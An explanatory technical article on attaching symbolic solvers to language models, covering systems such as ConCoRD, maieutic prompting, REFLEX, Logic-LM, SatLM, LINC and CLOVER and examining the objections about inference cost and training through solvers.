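# Why external symbolic solvers add inference cost for language models, and why they cannot easily be trained through

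## Language models, solvers and the two objections to joining them

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles ordinary language well but makes logical mistakes. A solver is a program that searches for the answer to a problem by fixed rules. It rarely makes logical mistakes, but it accepts only problems written in formal notation. In the early 2020s, researchers began to combine the two, using the model for the language and the solver for the logic. Other researchers prefer to train the model to get the logic right on its own, and some of them object that the solver adds computation to each query and that it makes training harder.

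### Reading a belief off a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores are converted into probabilities that add up to one by giving a token with score s the probability exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens. The program picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, appends it and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Further training turns the model into an assistant, but using it is still text completion, as Szeider (2026) explains in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on solvers and language models.

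Suppose the text is "Is a sparrow a bird?" and the model gives 0.90 to "yes", 0.06 to "no" and the remaining 0.04 to all other tokens together. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, treat the 0.90 as the model's degree of belief that a sparrow is a bird. In symbols, with z for the truth value of the statement:

p(z = true) = p(next token = "yes" | "Is a sparrow a bird?")

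When Calanzone and colleagues need a verdict instead of a probability, they take the model's most likely next token. The statement counts as true if that token is on a list of affirmative tokens ("yes", "true", "Y" and so on), false if it is on the matching negative list, and undetermined otherwise. "Belief" here is a technical term for the probability of producing a word. They warn that the answer can depend heavily on how the question is phrased, so they use several phrasings.

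Next-token training does not force beliefs of this kind to agree with one another. If the model gives 0.90 to "yes" for "Is a sparrow a bird?", it should give about 0.10 to "yes" for "Is a sparrow not a bird?", but it calculates the two separately, from different texts. Calanzone and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B, a large model that Meta released in 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. It also classed an albatross as a virus, violating a rule that animals are not viruses. Logical consistency is the share of applicable rules that a set of answers does not violate. A rule of the form "if A then B" applies when the model affirms A. If the model affirms A in ten rules and denies B in two of them, its consistency is 0.8. Answers can be false and still get a perfect score, because false answers can be consistent with one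 another.

### Solvers, provers and checkers

The simplest formal problem in this field is SAT, short for satisfiability: finding true/false values that make a logical formula true, or showing that none exist. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give a small example with three variables and four conditions, known as clauses:

- x1 or x2 or x3
- not x1, or not x2, or not x3
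- not x1, or x2
- x2 or x3

A solver might begin by guessing that x1 is true. The third clause then forces x2 to be true, and with both true, the second clause forces x3 to be false. All four clauses now hold after a single guess. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver backs up and tries another value. Modern solvers also analyse the contradiction and add a clause that rules out its cause, so the search does not reach the same contradiction for the same reason again.

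A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, and no known method is fast on every formula. SAT was the first problem proved to be NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of other hard problems. In practice, though, Szeider notes that current solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, apparently because formulas from real applications have a structure that the search exploits. Fichte and colleagues add that the same solvers still do badly on certain random and cryptographic formulas.

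Contradictory beliefs make an unsatisfiable formula, for which an answer of "no solution" is not much use. MaxSAT is a version of SAT that handles such cases. Its hard clauses must hold, its soft clauses carry weights, and the solver maximises the total weight of the soft clauses that hold. For example, the hard clause might be "if a sparrow is a bird, then it is an animal", and the soft clauses "a sparrow is a bird", with weight 9, and "a sparrow is not an animal", with weight 6. The hard clause rules out keeping both soft clauses. The solver therefore concludes that a sparrow is a bird and an animal, which keeps weight 9, rather than neither, which keeps weight 6.

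An SMT solver is a SAT solver extended with theories such as integer arithmetic, so that a clause can be about numbers. Given whole numbers x and y with x > 10, y = x + 2 and y < 11, it reports that no solution exists. The best known SMT solver is Z3, from Microsoft. The programming guide *Z3 API in Python* lists its three possible results as "sat", "unsat" and "unknown". "Unknown" means that Z3 could not determine whether a solution exists, and a system that relies on Z3 needs a way to handle that result.

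Theorem provers search for a formal proof, typically of a general statement. A prover derives "every sparrow is an animal" from "every sparrow is a bird" and "every bird is an animal", and outputs the steps. If the statement does not follow from the premises, the search may never end.

A proof checker only verifies proofs that someone else supplies, but once it accepts a proof, a reader doesn't need to trust the model that proposed it. Szeider's tutorial gives an example about Latin squares, which are n × n grids in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and every column. The imbalance of a Latin square measures how unevenly the pairs of symbols are spaced. An AI agent working with a human researcher found a proof that the imbalance is at least 4n(n − 1)/9 whenever n leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. This took thirty sessions over six days, most of them dead ends. The checker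 Lean 4 then verified the bound, in about 340 lines of formal text.

### What a solver guarantees

When a solver works as it should, its answer is correct for the encoding, the formal version of the problem it received. If the solver returns an assignment, anyone can easily check it by substituting the values and seeing whether every clause holds. An answer that no solution exists is harder to confirm, and Fichte and colleagues recount that for a long time there was no technique for doing so. Solvers can now output a trace of their reasoning for an independent program to check, but these traces can be enormous. The one for a well-known problem about Pythagorean triples may exceed 200 terabytes.

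Solvers also have bugs, like other software. Paxian and Biere (2026), in *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, spent 100 hours running 43 solvers from recent MaxSAT competitions on millions of automatically generated problems and found previously unknown failures in almost all of them. In the most alarming case, a solver that issues certificates with its answers returned a suboptimal answer, and its own verifier accepted the certificate. The problems were designed to trigger failures, so these results are weak evidence of how often a solver errs on ordinary queries. The organisers of the 2024 competition made the failing cases a compulsory test for entrants, which helped to cut the average failure rate by more than half.

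A larger gap lies outside the solver, which guarantees only that its answer is right for the encoding it receives. If the two weights in the sparrow example are swapped, so that "a sparrow is not an animal" carries 9 and "a sparrow is a bird" carries 6, the solver returns a sparrow that is neither bird nor animal. That answer is correct for those weights, so checking inside the solver would not reveal a problem. Weights taken from a language model's probabilities are only as good as those probabilities. The clauses can also misstate the problem. Szeider's example is a fair timetable, which is easy to describe in words but very hard to express as constraints.

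Szeider's *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* describes a system in which a language model translates a problem stated in English into an encoding for a SAT, MaxSAT or Z3 solver. The software checks each new piece of the encoding for errors of form as the model adds it. Errors of meaning can pass this check, so a second agent reviews the outcome, seeing only the original problem, the encoding and the result. If the solver finds a solution, the reviewer checks it against the problem's conditions. If the solver reports that none exists, the reviewer looks for missing or spurious conditions in the encoding, since an extra condition can make a solvable problem unsolvable. This review catches some mistakes, but the reviewer is also a language model, so its judgment is not exact like the solver's.

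### Gradients and backpropagation

A language model contains many adjustable numbers, called weights (unrelated to the weights in MaxSAT). Training changes them to reduce the error, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that measure how the error changes when that weight changes slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

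In a toy model with one weight w, the probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)), and the error is −ln p, which falls to zero as p approaches 1. If w is about 0.405, p is 0.60. The slope of the error with respect to p is −1/p, or about −1.67, and the slope of p with respect to w is p(1 − p), or 0.24. Their product, −0.40, is the slope of the error with respect to w. Because this slope is negative, raising w reduces the error. A step of 0.40 takes w to about 0.805 and p to about 0.69.

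Real models have far more steps between a weight and the error, but the rule is the same. If w determines a, a determines b, b determines c, and c determines the error E, then

slope of E in w = (slope of E in c) × (slope of c in b) × (slope of b in a) × (slope of a in w)

Backpropagation computes such products for all the weights, working backwards from the error and reusing each partial product for earlier steps. Suppose the four slopes, in the order of the formula, are −1.5, 0.8, 2 and 0.5. Their product is −1.2, and its sign gives the direction in which to move w. If the 0.8 were 0, the product would be 0. Every weight that affects the error only through that step would then have slope zero, and gradient descent would leave it unchanged. Weights that enter after the step could still be trained, as could weights with another route to the error, because the slopes along different routes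 add up. A very small factor is less of a problem than zero, because it shrinks the product but still gives a direction. A solver's output jumps between fixed values instead of changing smoothly, so the slope at the solver step is zero almost everywhere.

### Training cost and inference cost

Inference is running a trained model to get an answer. Its cost is the computation, time and money that the operator spends on each query. Training is a one-time expense that the developer can spread over all later queries.

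This matters when comparing a solver with extra training. Suppose the extra training takes T of machine time, the solver adds s to each query, and the model will answer N queries. The solver adds N × s in total, so training uses less machine time once N exceeds T/s. If training takes ten hours and the solver adds half a second per query on the same machine (both figures are invented), the break-even point is 72,000 queries. A popular service passes that quickly, while a research project may never reach it. The comparison assumes that both approaches give equally good answers.

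### The two objections

*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, a workshop paper by Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), raises both objections in one paragraph. The paper proposes a method for training language models to apply rules without contradicting themselves. Before describing the method, it discusses systems that use a tool such as a MaxSAT solver at inference time. One of these is ConCoRD, which uses the solver to revise a model's answers.

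They write that such systems depend on "the constant availability of a reasoner". Some also need a natural language inference model, a second neural network that judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Their first objection is that these requirements "can increase the cost of inference for every reasoning step". Their second is that teaching the model itself to reason is "not possible or hindered", because backpropagating through a solver is hard. For this they cite work by Pogančić and colleagues on the problem.

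The 2025 conference paper repeats both sentences almost word for word. In its related-work section, Calanzone and colleagues again say that backpropagating through these tools is hard. They also object that a solver can guarantee consistent facts within one call, but not that the same facts will get the same answers in different calls. For example, a solver might judge that a sparrow is a bird in one batch of questions but not in the next, if the other questions change which set of answers has the greatest total weight.

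Each objection, as worded, contains more than one claim. The cost objection is partly that a system that needs a solver stops working properly when the solver is unavailable, and partly that inference cost "can" rise, not that it must. The training objection includes both "not possible" and "hindered", which are very different claims, because a cleverer method may overcome an obstacle that merely hinders training. The two objections also affect different people. A company that runs a finished model with a solver attached has the added inference cost on every query but never has to compute a gradient. A laboratory that uses a solver only in training has to deal with the gradient, but the model it ships has no added inference cost for users.

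## How solvers are attached to language models

Researchers have attached solvers to language models in two main ways. In the correction design, the model answers a batch of questions, and a solver then changes some of the answers to make them consistent with each other. The solver can overrule a right answer because it conflicts with a wrong one. In the translation design, the model rewrites the problem in formal notation, and the solver works out the answer. If the model mistranslates the problem, the answer can be wrong even though the solver made no mistake.

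### ConCoRD step by step

ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection), which Calanzone and colleagues mention in their objections, follows the correction design. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, introduce it with a mistake by Macaw, a question-answering model that answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?". ConCoRD takes the model's answers to a batch of questions and looks for a better combination, without retraining the model.

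In ConCoRD, the language model first produces candidate answers, each with a probability. A yes/no question needs only one candidate, which is either true or false. For an open question, ConCoRD keeps the few most likely answers.

A small language model turns each question and its answer into a statement, such as "A sparrow has feet". An NLI model then labels each pair of statements as entailment, contradiction, equivalence or no relation, and gives a confidence for the label. The NLI model replaces the logical rules that people had to collect in advance for earlier systems of this kind.

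ConCoRD combines the beliefs and the relations in a factor graph. This is a way to score a whole set of answers by multiplying small terms, or factors, each of which depends on only a few of the answers. There are three kinds:

- For each belief to which the model gives probability p, the factor is p/(1 − p) if the set of answers holds the belief true, and 1 if it does not.
- For each relation that the NLI model found with confidence c, the factor is 1 if the answers respect the relation, and 1 − c if they violate it.
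- For each question with several candidates, the factor is 1 if the set picks exactly one of them, and 0 otherwise.

The odds of the belief are p/(1 − p). They are above 1 when the model assigns the belief a probability above 0.5, so accepting such a belief raises the score. Violating a relation that has confidence 0.9 cuts the score to a tenth.

Suppose the model gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.95 and "a sparrow has feet" only 0.4. Taken one at a time, the answers are yes and no. The NLI model judges with confidence 0.9 that the first statement entails the second. The odds are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and there are four possible sets of answers:

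| A sparrow is a bird | A sparrow has feet | Factors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 19 × 0.67 × 1 | 12.67 |
| yes | no | 19 × 1 × 0.1 | 1.9 |
| no | yes | 1 × 0.67 × 1 | 0.67 |
| no | no | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |

The best set has two yeses, so ConCoRD changes the second answer from no to yes.

With dozens of beliefs there are too many combinations to list, so ConCoRD searches them with RC2, a MaxSAT solver. The factor graph multiplies factors and MaxSAT adds weights, so ConCoRD uses logarithms to convert the products into sums. In the example, the solver receives three soft clauses: "a sparrow is a bird" with weight ln 19 = 2.94, "a sparrow does not have feet" with weight ln 1.5 = 0.41, and "if a sparrow is a bird, it has feet" with weight ln 10 = 2.30. No assignment satisfies all three, so the solver gives up the clause with the lowest weight, "a sparrow does not have feet."

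The solver's choice depends on the model's probabilities. If the model gave "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of only 0.55, the odds would be 1.22. Two yeses would then score 0.81 and two noes would still score 1, so the solver would restore consistency by marking "a sparrow is a bird" false.

The same mechanism works on open questions. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The NLI model labels the two statements contradictory, and the best-scoring set keeps Tbilisi for Georgia and uses the second candidate, Kabul, for Afghanistan.

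### Settings that balance the two models

Neither the language model nor the NLI model is fully reliable, and their reliability varies from task to task. ConCoRD therefore weights the language model against the NLI model using a setting β between 0 and 1. It raises every odds factor to the power β and every relation factor to the power 1 − β. At β = 1 the solver returns the language model's original answers, and at β = 0 it optimizes only for consistency. ConCoRD also discards any relation in which the NLI model's confidence is below a threshold λ.

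Mitchell and colleagues tuned both settings on a small set of questions with known answers. For Macaw-Large, the smaller of the two Macaw models they tested, the best values were β = 0.753 and λ = 0.855. With those values, the sparrow entailment passes the threshold at 0.9. Two yeses still beat the original answers, but by 6.8 to 5.2 instead of 12.67 to 1.9.

ConCoRD also has to correct a bias against beliefs with many consequences. Suppose "a sparrow is a bird" entails twenty other statements and the model wrongly denies three of them. Each denial multiplies the score by another 1 − c, and the solver can avoid all three penalties by denying that a sparrow is a bird. To discourage this, the correction gives an entailment the full factor of 1 only when both of its statements are true. If the entailment is satisfied in another way, for instance because the first statement is false, the factor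 is the square root of 1 − c, or about 0.32 at a confidence of 0.9. For Macaw-3B, the larger model, this correction accounted for more than half of ConCoRD's gain in the test described next.

### Results on BeliefBank

The main test used BeliefBank, a collection of 12,636 facts that relate 85 entities, such as a lion or a poodle, to 601 properties. Templates turn the facts into questions like "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?". BeliefBank also contains 4,060 hand-collected rules, which are withheld from ConCoRD but can be used to check whether its answers are consistent.

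Mitchell and colleagues measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances the share of "yes" answers that are right against the share of true facts that got a "yes". They chose it over the percentage of correct answers because the right answer to most of the questions is no. ConCoRD raised Macaw-Large's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. It raised Macaw-3B's F1 from 0.855 to 0.931 and its consistency from 0.871 to 0.947.

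Surprisingly, F1 was lower when the solver used the hand-collected rules instead of the NLI model's relations, at 0.862 for Macaw-Large and 0.905 for Macaw-3B. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better here than strictly following a list of rules.

The gains are net of the right answers that ConCoRD made wrong. For Macaw-3B, it changed 1,000 answers, about 8% of the total, correcting 723 and making 277 wrong. The ratio was similar for LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures. ConCoRD corrected 576 of its answers and made 238 wrong, raising accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6%. In one of the harmful cases, the model assigned high confidence to a wrong answer, and the solver changed a right answer to match it.

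### Maieutic prompting: a tree of explanations

While ConCoRD needs a batch of related questions, *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) starts from a single true/false question and has the language model generate the related statements. The name refers to Socrates' method of questioning people to expose contradictions in their beliefs.

To answer whether Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*, the method asks the model to complete both "True, because" and "False, because", whichever answer it favours. The second prompt might produce "Captain Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*". The model then judges that explanation and, separately, its negation. If it judges one true and the other false, Jung and colleagues call the explanation logically integral and stop there. If it judges both true or both false, the method treats the explanation as a new question and asks for reasons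 for and against it. The resulting tree has at most two levels and 18 explanations. The method removes any branch that does not end in a logically integral statement.

The statements at the ends of the branches become weighted clauses. The weight of a statement E measures how strongly the model prefers it to its negation:

weight = (p(true | E) − p(true | not E)) / (p(true | E) + p(true | not E))

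If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation, the statement's weight is 0.6. Other clauses connect the statements, for example "if Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*, he is not part of *Star Wars*". A MaxSAT solver then picks truth values for the whole tree, including the original question. An NLI model supplied the connecting clauses in the best version. On one test, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 65.6% when these clauses came from the language model's own probabilities instead.

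Jung and colleagues tested maieutic prompting with a version of GPT-3 on three sets of true/false questions about common sense and facts, on which guessing would get about half right. Asked directly, the model got 58.1% right on Com2Sense, 54.1% on CSQA 2.0 and 60.3% on CREAK. Maieutic prompting raised these figures to 72.5%, 69.5% and 85.2%. Sampling more text does not explain the gain, because a majority vote over 20 independently sampled explanations, more than the largest possible tree contains, reached only 61.4%, 60.8% and 70.5%. The improvement seems to come from comparing the explanations with each other, which a vote does not do.

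### REFLEX: more consistency, the same accuracy

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) builds a much larger structure of this kind for multiple-choice questions. Its system, REFLEX, turns each option into a statement and asks the model for premises that would support it, then for premises that would support those, and so on. For each statement it also adds the negation, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. The model gives a confidence for every statement and rule. The graph has over 350 statements per question on average, and RC2 finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that makes it consistent.

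In the paper's opening example, the model labels as true both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth", with higher confidence in the spider claim. The graph links the giraffe claim to "a giraffe is a mammal" and "mammals give live birth", and the solver rejects the spider claim.

On three sets of science questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 86–88% to about 96%. Accuracy barely changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9%, from 74.0% to 75.0%, and from 80.2% to 80.0%.

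The solver more or less maximises consistency, so higher consistency is unsurprising. Accuracy improves only if the model's right beliefs outweigh its wrong ones where they conflict. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked a rule that the right answer needed, and in about another 30%, the solver failed to correct a false belief. One question asked which kind of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model had rightly rejected river deltas, but it also strongly believed that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The solver's inference from these two beliefs was valid, but one of them was false, so it changed the right answer to a wrong one.

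Kassner and colleagues think the main benefit is that, after the correction, a user can trace each answer back through the statements that support it. That may be useful even if accuracy stays the same, although they did not test it with users.

### Consistency holds only within one call

Calanzone and colleagues object that consistency does not carry over from one solver call to the next, and their objection applies to all three systems. ConCoRD's scores for the sparrow show how this happens. Suppose a user asks only whether a sparrow has feet. The solver then has one belief, with odds of 0.67, and no relations. Accepting the belief scores 0.67 and rejecting it scores 1, so the answer is no. If the user asks the same question together with "Is a sparrow a bird?", the answer about feet is yes. The two replies contradict each other, even though each is consistent within its own call. The solver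 corrects the language model's answers without changing its weights, so the model is the same in both cases.

In the BeliefBank test, Mitchell and colleagues put all the questions about one entity into one batch, and their consistency rules only connect facts about the same entity. The score of 0.920 therefore measures agreement among answers that the solver processed together, not agreement across batches. Jung and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in maieutic prompting, which relates statements within one tree, so an explanation found for one question does not influence another.

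The obvious remedy is to give the solver a memory of earlier answers. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one belief graph across many questions, and the 2021 system for which BeliefBank was made already stored the model's earlier answers, though it relied on hand-written rules. ConCoRD could do something similar with few changes. In one experiment, Mitchell and colleagues gave it a sentence from a reference text and fixed that sentence as true, so the solver had to choose an answer compatible with it. This raised the F1 of their largest model on that test from 0.332 to 0.351. A stored answer could replace the reference sentence, but an early mistake would then constrain every later answer. The objection is therefore right about these systems as built, but it applies only to solvers without memory.

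### Translating the whole problem: Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC

In 2023, three groups published systems in which the language model only translates the problem into the solver's input language. The premises come from the problem, so the solver does not need to account for the model's beliefs about the world.

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, divide the work into three stages. The language model first reads a description of a formal notation with a few worked examples, and writes the problem in that notation. A solver computes the result. Then a fixed rule or another call to the language model turns the result back into an answer in words. One of their examples is a puzzle about three vehicles of different ages. The station wagon is the oldest, the minivan is newer than the convertible, and the question is which vehicle is the second-newest. With 1 for the oldest and 3 for the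 newest, the encoding is:

- station_wagon, convertible and minivan each take a value from {1, 2, 3}
- station_wagon = 1
- minivan > convertible
- all three values differ

The only solution is station_wagon = 1, convertible = 2, minivan = 3, so the convertible is the second-newest. The model only has to express each condition, because the solver combines them.

Logic-LM uses a different solver, such as Z3 or the theorem prover Prover9, for each type of problem. If the solver rejects an encoding because of a syntax error, the system falls back on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step in ordinary language before answering.

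*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the solver Z3 for every task. One of its arithmetic problems shows what the solver adds. Alex, Stan and Adelwolfe have caught 339 Pokémon between them. Alex has 5 more than Stan, and Stan has 13 fewer than 4 times as many as Adelwolfe. The task is to find how many Stan has. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model used X for two different quantities and answered 66. When it wrote an ordinary computer program, it had to work out a formula for the answer, got it wrong and produced −94. In SatLM, the model only copied the three conditions as equations, and Z3 solved them to get the right answer, 147.

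Ye and colleagues also measured the effects of the encoding and the solver separately. On GSM-Sys, a set of word problems that lead to systems of equations, chain-of-thought prompting got 46.5% right. Accuracy rose to 54.5% when the model wrote a formal encoding first and then solved it in words, and to 69.4% when Z3 solved the same kind of encoding. The solver therefore improved accuracy about twice as much as the encoding did. On the broader collection from which GSM-Sys comes, where many problems need only a simple chain of calculations, SatLM scored 71.8%, slightly below the 72.7% for ordinary programs.

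In LINC (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), the language model translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, a notation for statements about all or some objects of a kind. The theorem prover Prover9 then labels the conclusion true, false or uncertain. Because translations vary, LINC samples ten of them, discards those with grammatical errors and takes the most common result.

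The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that Pan and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Olausson and colleagues reported with and without the solver. The models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the figures show where solvers helped at the time, not how much they would help now.

| System and language model | Test | Chain of thought | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|
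| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | PrOntoQA (chains of simple rules) | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | ProofWriter (longer sets of rules) | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | FOLIO (problems written by experts) | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| SatLM, code-davinci-002 | GSM-Sys | 46.5 | 69.4 |
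| SatLM, code-davinci-002 | ProofWriter, hardest part | 80.1 | 99.7 |
| LINC, GPT-4 | ProofWriter | about 72 | 98.3 |
| LINC, GPT-4 | FOLIO | 75.3 | 72.5 |

The solver helped most when the sentences were easy to translate and the deductions were long. ProofWriter's problems are computer-generated, with short, regular sentences, and some need five steps of deduction. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on problems with two or more steps when it reasoned in words, but was nearly perfect with Prover9 however many steps the problem needed. With the prover, StarCoder+, a much smaller open model, beat GPT-4's chain-of-thought score by 10 percentage points. FOLIO's sentences are more natural and harder to formalise, and there the prover gave GPT-4 no advantage. GPT-4's slightly lower score with the prover in the table is not a statistically significant difference.

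Logic-LM with GPT-4 scored 43% on AR-LSAT, and the solver accounts for about 20 of those percentage points. Only 32.6% of GPT-4's encodings ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer. The rest of the score came from the fallback to chain of thought.

### Why a wrong translation gives a confident wrong answer

Some translation errors are easy to catch. A missing bracket makes the solver reject the encoding. Contradictory conditions have no solution. If the model omits a condition, there may be several solutions where there should be one. SatLM checks for all three problems and gives no answer if it finds any.

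Translation errors are dangerous when the encoding is still grammatical and has exactly one solution. Suppose the model misreads "newer" in the vehicle puzzle and writes minivan < convertible. The solver returns station_wagon = 1, minivan = 2, convertible = 3, and the system reports that the minivan is the second-newest. The output looks the same as that of a correct run, because the solver guarantees only that its answer satisfies the encoding. The solver also gives no probability with its answer, so a user cannot see that the model nearly chose a different translation. Pan and colleagues report a real case in which GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote that Dan ranked higher than Eve.

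Ye and colleagues counted how often the checks caught failures. On GSM-Sys, SatLM declined to answer 10.0% of the problems and answered another 20.6% incorrectly, so the checks missed about two thirds of the failures. They caught a much larger share on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, where SatLM declined 24.0% and answered only 7.7% incorrectly. How well the solver protects against errors evidently depends on whether a typical mistake in that kind of problem produces a contradiction or just a different solution.

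Missing information can also make a prover return a wrong answer. In one problem that Olausson and colleagues analysed, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4 translated both sentences but did not add that Harry is a person, which any reader takes for granted, so Prover9 could not apply the rule and returned "uncertain". In another problem, the model turned the description of Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician into a single property, NaziGermanPolitician, so Prover9 could not derive that Schmidt was German. An answer of "uncertain" means that the premises do not settle the question, which is false here.

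Two common safeguards are weak against errors of meaning. The first sends the solver's error messages back to the model and asks for a corrected encoding. When Pan and colleagues did this with GPT-4 on FOLIO, the share of encodings that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the share of those that gave the right answer fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages can help the model fix syntax, but an encoding with the wrong meaning does not trigger one. The second safeguard, used in LINC, takes a vote over several translations. This removes random errors, but if the model misunderstands a sentence in the same way in most of the translations, the vote will favor the wrong answer.

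Stronger models can still mistranslate problems into logic. *Divide and Translate* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested Logic-LM with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Given the sentence "The Sales division is toured on two consecutive days ..." GPT-4o translated the first half correctly but turned the second half into a formula that is always true, so the solver was missing that constraint. On AR-LSAT, only about half of the encodings that ran gave the right answer.

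Ryu and colleagues' own system, CLOVER, works on the translation step without training the model to write encodings. It splits a complex sentence into a simple core and its additions, then has the model translate the core first and then longer and longer versions of the sentence. It does this in several ways, which takes extra model calls and produces several candidate formulas. A solver then looks for a situation in which two candidates disagree. For the sentence about the Sales division, this could be a week with tours on Monday, Tuesday and Friday, which the faulty formula allows and a correct one forbids. CLOVER asks the language model whether that week fits the original sentence, which is easier than judging a formula, and drops the formula that conflicts with its answer.

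With GPT-4o, CLOVER raised accuracy from Logic-LM's 42.4% to 62.8% on AR-LSAT, and from 45.4% to 75.4% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. The share of AR-LSAT encodings that ran rose from 33.8% to 59.7%. Of the CLOVER encodings that ran, 78.3% led the solver to the right answer and the rest to a wrong one.

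## Where the extra cost at inference comes from

A solver can make a query slower or more expensive in five ways. The language model may have to write more than it would to answer directly, and a second model may have to judge how statements relate to each other. The solver needs time to search. An encoding that fails to run requires another attempt, and the system has to wait for a separate process to return its result.

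For the translation design, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, write the cost of a query as a sum:

cost = formalising + verifying + solving + repairing

In formalising, the model writes the encoding. Verifying means checking that each condition has a basis in the problem's text, and repairing means correcting faulty encodings. Ramírez and Alvarez timed these steps on a laptop with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. On one set of ordering puzzles, the model took 11.32 seconds per puzzle and the solver took 2.93 milliseconds, about 0.03% of the time.

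That share is tiny only because the puzzles were small. They had at most seven objects, so the solver could try every ordering, of which there are at most 5,040. Fifteen objects have more than a trillion orderings, so the same solver would be too slow to use.

### Extra statements and the pairs between them

In the correction design, most of the computation happens before the solver starts. ConCoRD needs the language model's answer to each question, which the user wanted anyway, and the NLI model's predictions of how those answers relate. Order matters because A can entail B without B entailing A, so n beliefs form n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Ten beliefs give 90 pairs, and 100 give 9,900.

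BeliefBank has about 149 facts per entity. If the NLI model judges every ordered pair of facts about an entity, it makes roughly 22,000 judgements per entity and 1.9 million for the whole collection. Each judgement takes little compute, because the NLI model is small and can process many pairs at once, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of beliefs. Splitting 100 beliefs into two batches of 50 would cut the pairs from 9,900 to 4,900, but the solver would miss every conflict between the two batches.

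Maieutic prompting generates extra statements that models then have to check. For a single true/false question, the version that Jung and colleagues tested writes up to six explanations and then up to two more for each of those, for a maximum of 18. The language model has to judge each explanation both as stated and negated, which takes up to 36 judgements. With the original question there are up to 19 statements, so the NLI model may have to compare as many as 342 ordered pairs.

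A full tree grows exponentially with its depth, and a third level would bring this one to 42 explanations. Ending branches early avoids generating some of them. Larger trees did not improve accuracy on Com2Sense, one of the test sets. Accuracy was 72.5% with two levels and 72.4% with three, and widening the tree from three explanations per answer to ten gave 72.1%.

### ConCoRD's running time

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that ConCoRD requires more computation at inference, but their timings show that the solver accounts for only a small part of it. The solver averaged under 4 milliseconds per question on BeliefBank and under 1 millisecond on questions about images. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, it averaged under 20 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time taken by the question-answering and NLI models.

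These are averages, and a few problems are much harder than the rest. Mitchell and colleagues therefore limited the solver to 30 seconds on BeliefBank and 10 seconds on images, though they found only one batch that it could not solve efficiently. They needed no limit for Natural Questions.

Calanzone and colleagues timed a full run over BeliefBank on one Nvidia A30 GPU. ConCoRD with Macaw-Large took 3,669 seconds, including the question-answering model, the NLI model and the solver. Their fine-tuned Macaw-Large, run without an NLI model or solver, took 2,405 seconds. ConCoRD therefore took 1,264 seconds (53%) longer, not counting the time spent on fine-tuning.

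Combining the two sets of timings puts the solver's share of the extra time at about 4%. The run covered 13,708 facts, and at 4 milliseconds each the solver would need about 55 seconds. Most of the other 1,209 seconds must have gone on extra model calls. This estimate is rough because the timings come from two papers and probably two different machines. But even if the solver had been five times slower on the second machine, it would account for only about a fifth of the extra time.

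Mitchell and colleagues' tuning of ConCoRD also suggests that the model calls can take far longer than the solver. They first computed and stored the model's answers and the NLI relations for 1,072 facts, which took up to two hours on a GPU with the largest NLI models. They then tried 300 combinations of settings on a CPU in less than an hour. Each combination changes the weights and requires a new solver run, so each run over all the facts took at most 12 seconds on average.

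Most of ConCoRD's extra computation at inference, then, comes from the NLI model. A developer who already has a list of rules could drop that model and keep the solver, but ConCoRD's F1 on BeliefBank was lower with hand-collected rules than with the NLI model.

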